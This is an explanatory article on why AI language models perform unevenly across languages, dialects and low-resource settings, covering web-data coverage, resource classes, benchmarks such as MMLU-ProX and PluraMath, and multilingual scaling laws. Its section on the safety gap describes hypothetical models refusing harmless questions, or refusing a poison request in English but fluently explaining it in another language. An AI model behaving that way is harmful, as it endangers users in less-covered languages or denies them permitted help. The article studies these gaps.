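# Uneven AI performance across languages, dialects and low-resource settings

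## What makes a language or a setting low-resource

Uneven performance means that an AI system does the same task well for some people and badly for others, depending on their language, the form of it they speak or write, and the equipment they use to reach the system. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a two-year-old can take. In English, the answer may be right and include a warning about overdose. If the parent writes in Somali, or in Hindi typed with Latin letters, or speaks over a poor phone line, the same model may give the wrong dose, leave out the warning or refuse to answer.

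Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs that can answer questions, translate and write because they have learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text from the web, books and other collections. It can then continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reward the kind of answer that people prefer. The model also learns most of its refusals at this stage. It should decline to help with something harmful, but refusing a harmless question is also a failure.

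Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language that contributed little to the list may be split into several. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that turned web text in more than 1,000 languages into pretraining data. Because tokenizers differ so much in how finely they split words, the team measured the average number of tokens per word in nine languages before choosing a tokenizer with a list of about 250,000 tokens.

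Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. English has many that the whole field uses, but other languages have fewer. Penedo and colleagues found that many non-English tests were machine translations, some of which still contained English words. They tried 197 tasks across the nine languages they studied and kept 84 that were informative enough to compare small models early in training.

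### Coverage and the number of speakers

A language's coverage is the amount, variety and quality of the training material that a model has seen in it. A language with plenty of text can still have poor coverage if most of that text is scripture or machine-translated shop listings. Low-resource languages have little digital text, little labelled data (examples that people have marked with the right answer) and few software tools, while high-resource languages have a lot of all three. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a Stanford HAI white paper, reports that Swahili and Burmese lack data and that much of what exists represents the languages and their societies badly.

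Companies rarely publish the full contents of their training data, so researchers estimate language coverage from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies part of the web about once a month. Common Crawl says that a typical crawl contains more than two billion pages and that 64% of large language models have trained on its data. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test by the language-services company RWS of grammar and translation in 30 languages, compares languages' estimated shares of these pages with their numbers of first- and second-language speakers combined.

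| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% |

Nepali has about six times as many speakers as Finnish, but Finnish has seven times as many pages, or roughly forty times as many per speaker. Official status does not explain the gap, since both are national languages. Script does not explain it either. Thai has its own alphabet and the same share of pages as Finnish. Fijian, which uses Latin letters, and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, which uses Tibetan script, each have about 0.0001%.

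How much people write online in a language matters more than how many people speak it. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but Burkert and colleagues place it in the lowest of their three tiers because the internet in the Philippines is largely in English. English makes up an even larger share of prepared datasets than of raw web pages. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume, Chinese-only datasets 1.0% and Arabic-only datasets 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

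These shares are incomplete and approximate. According to the notes to Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, an automatic detector that recognises 160 languages assigns each HTML page to its main language. The world has more than 7,000 languages, so most have no row, and a page that mixes two languages counts only towards the main one. Detectors also make mistakes. In one example from Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test of such tools on web text, an English reference to an article on the names of Nigerian states, by an author with a Nigerian name, was labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Such mistakes hardly affect the share for English, but Dzongkha's 0.0001% of two billion pages is only 2,000 pages, so a few hundred wrong labels would change its share noticeably.

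English's share of the web also depends on whether pages or websites are counted. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, put it at 49.7% on 30 June 2026. A crawl is also only a sample of the web, and Common Crawl (2024) has said that its collection has always leaned towards English.

Developers filter crawled web text before training a model on it, and the filtering differs between languages. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best small models after discarding almost 65% of the documents that their detector had labelled as Swahili, because so many of the labels were doubtful. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, describes how its developers selected from Penedo and colleagues' web text. They kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents in twenty high-resource languages and drew documents at random in all the others. The twenty included Czech but not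 Hindi, which has several hundred million speakers. Czech made up 1.37% of the documents in that collection, which excludes English, and Hindi made up 0.45%.

Web shares also don't measure post-training. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their top tier, even though Czech and Indonesian have more web pages, because they say the leading laboratories give Korean and Arabic dedicated post-training and evaluation. A language can therefore be well covered in pretraining but poorly covered in post-training, or the reverse.

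### Classes of languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to sort languages by resources. It divides nearly 2,500 languages into six groups, numbered 0 to 5, based on how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. Labelled data is measured by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled data by Wikipedia pages.

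| Class and name | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
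| 4, Underdogs | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Much of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains nearly nine in ten of the languages but only about 15% of the speakers. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the divide with Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers and about 2 million Wikipedia articles, and Somali, which had about 18 million native speakers and about 5,500 articles.

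Researchers still use the classes; Penedo and colleagues took their resource levels from them in 2025. But the classes only roughly describe the data a 2026 model was trained on. They count datasets regardless of size and use Wikipedia to measure how much text a language has, although developers now train on web crawls many times larger. Languages in the same class can also differ in ways that matter in practice. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) compares two languages from class 1. Kalaallisut is the official language of Greenland and has about 50,000 speakers. Cherokee is endangered and has about 2,000 speakers, yet it ranks higher for digital support.

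### Four situations under one name

Researchers now use the term "low-resource" loosely. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) notes that it has been applied, for some tasks, to Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and Finnish, and proposes eleven dimensions to replace it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* found that about 65% of the papers it classified used the term for languages, some 27% for tasks or subject areas with few labelled examples, and 12% for experiments that withhold data to imitate scarcity (a paper could fall into more than one category). It helps anyone deploying a system to distinguish four situations, because they need different tests and fixes.

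Dzongkha is low-resource in the full sense. It has a written standard and state support, but little text for a model to learn from. More and better text would directly help models handle it.

Someone in Cairo who types the way people there speak is using a dialect of a well-covered language. Models are trained on a good deal of Arabic, and developers test them in Arabic, but usually in Modern Standard Arabic, the written form used in schools and newspapers, which differs considerably from everyday speech. A count of web text by language that lists Arabic as a single entry doesn't show how much of the text is Egyptian. Benchmarks can also exclude the dialect by design. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, so that speakers would agree on what is correct, and tested Arabic in its standard form.

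Mixed and romanised writing raises a different difficulty, since each language involved may be well covered on its own. Among the Kenyan YouTube comments in *GENDIS* (2026), a study of how people in India, Kenya and Nigeria discuss gender, English appears in 67% and Swahili in 51%, so at least 18% contain both. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the comments. It had trouble separating Swahili from Somali and from Sheng, the mixed speech of Kenyan cities, and it sometimes labelled local languages written in Latin letters as "Other". *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) describes Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters, as common among native speakers online.

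A setting can be low-resource even when its language has plenty of training data. A nurse who dictates in standard French can still get poor answers if the clinic has one cheap phone, the microphone picks up a generator, and the only model that runs offline is small and compressed. More French training text would do little to help her. The setting also includes the people around the system, and mistakes last longer if nobody on site has the time or training to review its answers.

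These situations often occur together. A Kenyan farmer who speaks a mix of Swahili and English into an old phone faces several at once, and a test in written standard Swahili would cover only part of the farmer's case.

### The capability gap and the safety gap

The capability gap is the difference in task success between a reference language, usually English, and another language or variety on equivalent tasks. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems in English and 70% of the same set in Nepali, the gap is 20 percentage points. The safety gap is the equivalent difference in how often the model behaves safely, which means refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and giving warnings when they are needed. Either gap can occur without the other.

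| | Behaves as safely as in English | Behaves less safely than in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Does tasks as well as in English** | Gives the right dose, with the usual warning | Gives the right dose but no warning, or fluently explains how to make a poison after refusing in English |
| **Does tasks worse than in English** | Makes mistakes in arithmetic and grammar, but still refuses the poison request and gives the usual warnings | Gives the wrong dose and no warning |

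Weak safety is easiest to overlook in a language the model handles well, because a fluent answer gives users and testers little reason for suspicion. Some older measurements suggest that the safety gap between languages does not closely match the capability gap. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores out of 100 that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 for models from 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English, 90.8 in Arabic and 79.0 in Japanese, although Japanese has almost nine times as many web pages as Arabic. Google's PaLM-2 scored 83.6 in German and 83.0 in Hindi, although the amount of text available in the two languages is very different. If safety had simply followed the amount of text, Japanese would have scored higher than Arabic. This evidence is inconclusive, because nobody measured task success on the same questions and the models are several generations old.

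## How capability is compared across languages

Researchers measure capability gaps between languages by asking a model the same questions in each language. Most published comparisons use a parallel test set, usually translated from an English benchmark, in which every question has a counterpart in every language and all versions share one answer key. A native test set has questions originally written in the language being tested, such as those from Korean professional exams.

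### Three ways to state a gap

If s(en) is a model's score in English and s(l) is its score in another language, l, the absolute gap is s(en) − s(l), in percentage points. The relative score is s(l) ÷ s(en), the model's score in l as a share of its English score. The worst-language score is the model's lowest score in any language tested.

The three can disagree about which of two models is better. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same exam questions in 29 languages. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B both had their lowest scores in Wolof, a language of Senegal. Qwen3-235B was run in a "thinking" mode, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

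| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English score | 65.7% | 80.7% | Qwen |
| Wolof score (worst language) | 28.5% | 36.9% | Qwen |
| Absolute gap | 37.2 points | 43.8 points | Llama |
| Relative score | 43.4% | 45.7% | Qwen |

Qwen is the better choice for a Wolof speaker because it gets about eight more questions in a hundred right than Llama. Llama has the smaller absolute gap between English and Wolof only because it is weaker in English. A developer could shrink an absolute gap by making a model worse in English, without helping speakers of any language.

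The relative score has a similar flaw. A model that scores 20% in English and 19% in Wolof has a relative score of 95%, even though it performs poorly in both. The worst-language score avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on which languages are tested. Without Wolof, Llama's worst score would be 31.6%, in Yoruba, and Qwen's would be 46.4%, in Zulu.

With many languages, researchers usually average. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, define the gap of a model tested in n languages, English included, as

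GAP = Σ max(s(en) − s(l), 0) ÷ (n − 1),

where the sum runs over every language except English. Applied to the scores of Xuan and colleagues, this formula gives an average gap of 6.0 points for Qwen and 10.3 for Llama, so Qwen now looks like the more even model. It stays within four points of its English score in 22 of the 28 other languages. Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu make up about two thirds of its total gap, and the average hides them.

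The "max" in the formula sets a language's gap to zero when the model does better in it than in English. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that Qwen2.5 did better in Korean than in English on science questions. A low English score can also make a model look fairer than it is. In the results of Xuan and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.6% in Serbian, its best language, so its gap for Yoruba is 15.6 points measured from English and 26.3 measured from Serbian.

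### The main test sets

The parallel sets differ in what they test and in how much people checked the translations. Global-MMLU is the broadest of the general-knowledge sets, while KMMLU is an example of a large native set, in Korean. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing mathematics test to languages that such tests usually omit.

| Test set | Languages | Size | Content | Source of the questions |
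|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 11,829 questions per language | Exam questions, up to ten options | A language model translated them; translators checked samples |
| BenchMAX | 17 | Ten tasks, from 164 to about 4,000 items | Instructions, code, reasoning, tool use, long documents, translation | Machine translation, then native speakers' edits |
| PluraMath | 18 | 500 problems per language | Mathematics from school to olympiad level | Machine translation, then native speakers' corrections |
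| Global-MMLU | 42 | About 600,000 questions in all | Exam questions, four options | Professionals, volunteers and Google Translate |
| KMMLU | 1 | 35,030 questions | Exam questions, four options | Korean originals |

Xuan and colleagues spent close to $80,000 on MMLU-ProX. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, then reviewed and revised its translation, and two OpenAI models looked for serious discrepancies. Professional translators checked 280 questions in each of 15 languages, or about 2% of each version. They rated accuracy at 4.70 out of 5 for Chinese and 4.14 for Wolof. The ratings for law in Yoruba were so low that the team translated the whole subject again.

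For BenchMAX, Huang and colleagues had three native speakers edit nearly every item and planned for a fourth to choose the best version. The fourth tended to pick whichever version came first, apparently because the three were so similar, so the team had a language model choose instead and swapped the order of the versions between comparisons.

PluraMath has fewer questions but covers much smaller languages. These include Upper Sorbian and Lower Sorbian, Slavic languages of eastern Germany with about 13,000 and 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers with degrees in computer science or mathematics checked every problem. They revised fewer than ten of the 500 in Hindi, but 496 in Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, and all 500 in both Kazakh and Uzbek.

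Three of the sets in that table have published checks by native speakers. None of the three covers Hausa, Somali, Tamil, Burmese, Tagalog, Persian or any indigenous language of the Americas. BenchMAX also lacks Hindi, and its only language from sub-Saharan Africa is Swahili. AfroBench fills part of this gap with 15 tasks in 64 African languages. But these comparisons largely leave out the languages in Joshi and colleagues' class 0, which have almost no data, and the lowest class PluraMath includes is class 1.

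Hämmerl and colleagues needed machine translation to produce the first draft of each problem, but many very small languages have no usable system, so people would have to translate every problem from scratch. As a result, testing is most expensive in the languages where a model is most likely to fail.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Developers publish less detail than researchers do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long, and about two of those pages are on multilingual performance. They cover two tests, Global-MMLU and MILU (a test set for the languages of India). Elsewhere, Anthropic warns in a single sentence that "Output quality varies by language."

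A high average across languages does not show how poorly a model performs in its worst language. *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 92.67% on MMMLU, a knowledge test translated into 14 languages other than English. If 13 of those languages scored 94%, the fourteenth would be at about 75%.

MMLU-ProX gives a finer breakdown, although the models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Here are the scores of four of them in selected languages.

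| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 65.7% |
| German | 76.4% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 59.8% |
| Hindi | 74.5% | 77.5% | 78.7% | 55.4% |
| Telugu | 65.9% | 71.9% | 77.9% | 47.9% |
| Swahili | 71.9% | 75.0% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| Zulu | 65.0% | 67.3% | 46.4% | 33.6% |
| Yoruba | 53.4% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 31.6% |
| Wolof | 43.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

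By mid-2025, the best models had almost no gap in German and a small one in Hindi, but large gaps in Yoruba and Wolof. Their ranking also changes by language. Qwen leads in Telugu by six points but trails DeepSeek-R1 in Zulu by more than twenty, so a buyer who chooses the best model in English may get a weaker one for Zulu.

Xuan and colleagues report gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages. That figure matches the difference between the highest and lowest scores when each language is represented by its best score from any model. A person using one model can face a larger gap, such as the 43.8 points between Qwen's scores in English and Wolof.

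PluraMath, an independent study published in July 2026, compared 27 models in the 18 languages it added and four high-resource ones. On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in the added languages. The difference was smallest in Greek and Polish, at 0.67 points, and largest in Chuvash and Amharic, at 4.86. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less across languages than those for the small models.

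Two or three points sounds like a gap that has nearly closed, but the scoring makes it look smaller than it may be. The test has four levels of difficulty, and each counts twice as much as the one below:

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) ÷ 15,

where a₁ is the accuracy on the easiest problems and a₄ on the hardest. A model that solves every easy problem and nothing else gets 6.7%. If it then lost 32 points of accuracy on the easy problems in Amharic, its overall score would fall by about 2.1 points. Most scores in the study were below 20%, so there was little room for a large absolute gap.

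The 2,000-token limit on answers also lowered scores, because many models did not finish reasoning within it. The limit may be tighter in some languages than in others. The team found that Hindi, Odia and Amharic problems took notably more tokens than English ones, and a model that reasons in such a language has room for fewer steps. This could explain part of Amharic's gap, though the team did not test it separately.

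### Whether larger models have smaller gaps

In early 2025, Huang and colleagues found little sign that larger models have smaller gaps between languages. If they did, the problem might disappear as developers build bigger systems. The researchers compared pairs of models from the same family and counted the tasks on which the larger one had the smaller GAP. For most families, this was only slightly more than half of the tasks. Gemma2-9B, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had smaller gaps than the 27-billion-parameter version on most tasks.

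Results on MMLU-ProX from later in 2025 show why it is hard to give a single answer. Xuan and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3, and the results given here are for the models without thinking mode.

| Qwen3 parameters | English | Hindi | Wolof | Zulu | Hindi gap | Wolof gap | Zulu gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 59.2% | 47.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 12.1 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion | 63.3% | 52.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 11.0 | 62.0 | 61.7 |
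| 14 billion | 68.6% | 58.8% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 9.8 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| 32 billion | 71.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% | 17.9% | 9.4 | 45.7 | 53.9 |
| 235 billion | 73.5% | 67.6% | 26.6% | 46.2% | 5.9 | 46.9 | 27.3 |

The gap between Hindi and English shrinks with each increase in model size. In Zulu, the three smallest models score no better than random guessing among ten options, so their gaps mostly reflect their English scores. From 4 to 32 billion parameters, the absolute gap in Zulu grows by almost four points, while the relative score rises from 15% to 25%. The largest model then halves the Zulu gap, but the Wolof score barely changes between the two largest sizes.

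Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reach a minimum size before it can do anything useful in some languages. The Zulu scores fit that idea, but size alone may not explain the jump, because the 235-billion-parameter model also has a different design that uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token.

Training a model to reason before it answers sometimes improved scores more than increasing its size did. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 with the same number of parameters. The two score about the same in English, but in Wolof R1 scores 58.6% and V3 scores 47.3%. Turning on thinking mode in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its Telugu score from 51.0% to 70.3% and its English score by only three points, which cut the gap between the two languages from about 21 points to under five. In Yoruba, however, its score fell from 25.7% to 18.8%.

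Training a model to reason can also make it worse at some tasks. Huang and colleagues tested small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got better at completing code, but its average mathematics score across the 17 languages fell from 63.4% to 46.9%. Its score for translating specialised text out of English fell from 53.9 to 13.5 on a 100-point scale. The small models tended to repeat themselves when they reasoned in languages other than English.

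The 2026 PluraMath results suggest that larger models are more consistent across languages, but they can't confirm it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ from the small models in training as well as size, and their developers have not published how large they are. Current evidence suggests that size helps most in languages where a model already has some ability, so size alone is not a good reason to assume that the next model will work in Wolof.

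### How the questions mislead

Translation errors usually make a gap between languages look larger than it is, because the model loses marks on questions that no longer make sense. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by giving two models the same tasks in raw machine translation and in an edited version. Llama 3.1 70B scored 47.8% on code completion with raw Google Translate output and 69.7% with the edited text. Its score for choosing the right software tool rose from 23.0% to 44.3% with editing, while its score on science questions hardly changed, from 33.7% to 35.8%.

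Translation causes the most problems for tasks with strict conditions. One item in BenchMAX asks for an advertisement that avoids the words "mileage" and "fuel". A Chinese version has to forbid the equivalent Chinese words, and the program that checks the answer has to look for the same ones. If the translator chooses one term and the program looks for another, a model that follows the instruction can still fail.

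Machine translation also tends to be worst in languages where a model has seen the least text, so its errors can be mistaken for the gap that researchers want to measure. The corrections in PluraMath only partly follow this pattern. Chuvash needed nearly 500 corrections and Greek only 27, but Odia, which is in the same resource class as Chuvash, needed fewer than ten because the team had a translation model built for Indian languages. Hämmerl and colleagues also found translation errors in the older test that they extended, and wrong answers in its English part.

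A correct translation may still differ from what a native speaker would write. It can keep English word order and idioms, which a model trained mostly on English may process more accurately than natural Wolof. A language model translated the questions in MMLU-ProX, so the benchmark doesn't test how models handle the spelling, phrasing and omissions in questions real people write. Testing on translated text would make a gap between languages look smaller than it is, but the studies here did not measure by how much.

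Translated benchmarks keep content tied to the culture they came from. BenchMAX includes an advertisement for a car that does 40 miles per gallon, and the Chinese version keeps those units, although Chinese drivers think in litres per 100 kilometres. That mismatch is harmless, but the problem is more serious in law, because the legal questions in MMLU, the American benchmark behind both Global-MMLU and MMLU-ProX, draw largely on American law. A model can answer them well in Yoruba and still be unable to answer questions about renting a flat in Lagos. Global-MMLU separates out the questions that depend on culture, which helps researchers see the problem, but it does not add the missing questions about Nigeria.

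Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Most parallel sets come from English originals that have been public for a year or more. PluraMath includes problems from well-known textbooks and olympiads, and warns that models may have memorised some of them, perhaps in several languages. If memorisation helps only when the question is in English, the gap between English and other languages looks too wide. If it also helps in Kazakh, the Kazakh score overstates how well the model can reason in that language, and the gap looks too narrow.

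Some odd scores probably reflect the test more than the model's ability in the language. InternLM3-8B scored 28.9% in Serbian on MMLU-ProX but 0.0% in Czech, although random guessing would score around 10%. GPT-4.1's score in Russian changed by 21.2 points depending on whether the prompt included five worked examples, while its Hindi score changed by 0.2. Five examples are unlikely to change a model's ability in Russian that much. It is more likely that the scoring program failed to recognise some of the answers.

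### What multiple choice leaves out

A multiple-choice test requires a model to understand the question, but not to write a sentence that a user could read. This matters for choosing a model as well as for measuring gaps. Huang and colleagues compared how four small models ranked on older multiple-choice tests with how they ranked on two tasks that require a model to produce an answer.

| Model | Picking an answer | Following written instructions | Completing code |
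|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 2nd | 4th | 4th |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4th | 1st | 1st |

The model that was best at producing answers was the worst at choosing them. Even the tasks that require producing answers don't test writing quality, since a program can check whether a reply has fewer than eight sentences without detecting bad grammar.

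Models look weaker on tests of grammar. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), the press release for the M-GATE test by Burkert and colleagues, makes that claim about some of the test's 30 languages. TrainAI is part of RWS, which benefits if customers doubt the models, so the claim needs independent confirmation. But a model could score above 90% on a knowledge test in a language and still write it badly, because the knowledge test doesn't require any writing.

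A model can also reason poorly and still give a correct answer. This matters to a student asking for help in Amharic, for example, who needs the explanation as much as the answer. Hämmerl and colleagues had people read samples of the models' reasoning. In the under-represented languages, the explanations were less coherent, and most of the models they examined often switched to English. They also cite a 2025 study by Ovalle and colleagues of 65,000 pieces of reasoning on Global-MMLU questions, which found that the reasoning failed to support the final answer at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts as in Latin script.

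A test that is too easy for a model also hides gaps between languages. Scores approach the maximum in every language, even if harder questions would still show differences. MMLU, the English source of MMMLU, also has mistakes in its answer key, as Huang and colleagues note, so a perfect model would not score 100%. Scores above 90% on such a test leave little room to tell languages apart. A very hard test can hide gaps too, as the low scores on PluraMath show, because a model that fails in every language will show only a small gap between them.

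### Why researchers keep using parallel sets

Native questions avoid most of these faults. They need no translation, they cover topics that matter locally, and they have no English version for a model to memorise. INCLUDE, a multilingual test of regional knowledge, is one set of such questions. A Korean exam is a better guide than a translated American one to how well a model will answer questions about Korean regulations.

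Native test sets can't measure the gap in a model's ability between languages. If a model scores 60% on a Korean exam and 70% on a Turkish one, it may be worse at Korean, or the Korean exam may be harder, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone. Huang and colleagues left regional knowledge out of BenchMAX for this reason. They wanted to test abilities that should not depend on language, such as arithmetic, where 1 + 1 has the same answer in English and Chinese.

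Parallel questions also let researchers compare results item by item, which can reveal differences that equal scores hide. A model that scores 80% in both English and Thai may have answered the same questions correctly in each language, or it may have missed an entirely different fifth of them, in which case its results match on only 60% of the questions. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. On most tasks, results for the two language versions matched on more than 75% of the items, but agreement was notably lower in low-resource languages and on science questions.

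A parallel set is the right tool for testing whether a model loses ability when the language changes, provided native speakers have checked the translation. A native set is better for deciding whether the model is good enough for a particular job in that language. A hospital in Addis Ababa would need results from a native set before using a model with patients, even if the model scored the same in English and Amharic on translated questions.

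## Why capability follows training-data coverage

Models tend to score lowest in the languages with the least training text. A model's score in a language depends on how much text in that language it was trained on, how much it can transfer from related languages, how many languages share its parameters, and how its tokenizer splits words. Developers control some of these factors, so two languages with similar amounts of text can have quite different results.

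*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of these effects. The researchers trained models 774 times on web text in more than 400 languages and tested them in 48. The models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. Because the researchers chose the training text, they could change one thing at a time and measure the result, which outsiders cannot do with a company's commercial model.

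### Text in the language itself

The study measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower loss is better. For a model trained on one language, the usual formula is

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to their results. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third as D grows.

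The collection that Longpre and colleagues used contains 2.8 trillion tokens of distinct English text and 770 million of Swahili. The last column of this table shows the loss their English formula would give for a model with 2 billion parameters if English had only as much text as the language in that row.

| Language | Distinct tokens in the collection | Loss from the English formula |
|---|---|---|
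| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.77 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.80 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.81 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 1.08 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 1.61 |

Increasing the amount of training text about tenfold, from Swahili's level to Hindi's, lowers the loss by 0.53, while increasing it nearly eightfold, from French's level to English's, lowers it by only 0.04. This helps explain why, by mid-2025, the best models had large gaps in Yoruba and Wolof but almost none in German, which has enough text even though it has far less than English.

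Developers can train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model reads D tokens in all, with D larger than U, Longpre and colleagues count the effective amount as

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ],

where λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. However often the model rereads the text, the effective amount never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). In Hindi and Swahili, the models reached the point where further rereading brought little improvement.

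These formulas count tokens without accounting for their quality. When Penedo and colleagues filtered their Swahili text, they found that a smaller collection can be more useful than a larger one. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that when developers give very low-resource languages a larger share of training than their amount of text would normally give them, the model trains repeatedly on a lot of noisy text and performs worse.

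### Help from related languages

A model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns from Spanish can help it with Catalan. To measure this cross-lingual transfer, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on a single language and another on an equal mix of that language and a second one. The mixed model has to read twice as many tokens to see the same amount of the first language. If the single-language model reaches a certain loss after d tokens and the mixed model reaches it after m tokens, the transfer score is

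(2d − m) ÷ d.

Suppose the single-language model needs 42 billion tokens. A mixed model scores zero if it needs 84 billion, because the second language has neither helped nor hurt. It scores +0.5 if it needs only 63 billion and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

The researchers measured fewer than 100 pairs of languages this way and estimated the rest from experiments that needed less compute. In a set of 30 languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Closely related languages also helped. *ATLAS*, a Google blog post about the study (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), reports that Norwegian gained most from Swedish and German, and Malay from Indonesian.

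Language pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, against −0.39 for pairs that do not. These negative averages mean that the languages in a typical pair hindered each other, but much less when they shared a script. Longpre and colleagues think this is because languages with a common script can share word fragments. Often one language helped another but was not helped in return. Across all pairs, the benefit of language A to language B was almost unrelated to the benefit of B to A (a correlation of −0.11). Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language considered.

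Transfer from other languages matters most for languages with little text. Longpre and colleagues built 2-billion-parameter models for single languages, either by training from scratch or by continuing to train a multilingual model. Training from scratch gave a better result only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Hindi and Swahili have far less distinct text than that, so a developer who wants a Swahili model would do better to start from a multilingual one.

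Researchers disagree about how far transfer between languages extends. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, an earlier study, proposes that the loss for a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training text. If so, adding French would not improve performance in Swahili. Longpre and colleagues compared this formula with their own, which gives separate weights to specific helper languages, on language mixtures that neither had been fitted to. The family-based formula explained 70% of the variation in loss. Theirs explained 82%, but only 66% without those weights. The result suggests some transfer between families, although the researchers were testing their own formula against a rival's.

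### Sharing one model among many languages

Each added language can help the others, but it also gives the model more to learn with the same number of parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the "curse of multilinguality". *Lost in Translation* (2023) makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that multilingual models cannot work equally well in all languages because the more languages a model learns, the less it captures of what is unique to each.

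Longpre and colleagues put numbers on the curse by adding the number of languages to the formula for loss:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss in the language tested |
| L∞ | Loss that no larger model or amount of text would remove |
| K | Number of languages in training |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Training tokens in the language tested |
| A, B | Constants that set the size of each term |
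| α, β | How quickly the loss falls as the model or the text grows |
| φ | How much each term for model size grows as languages are added |
| ψ | How much the term for text changes as languages are added |

The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the model-size term of the loss by about 8% (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08). The fitted value of ψ is −0.04, so the same doubling lowers the text term by about 3% (2^−0.04 ≈ 0.97). The text term falls because the model learns something about each language from the others. Both figures assume that model size and the amount of training text in the tested language stay the same.

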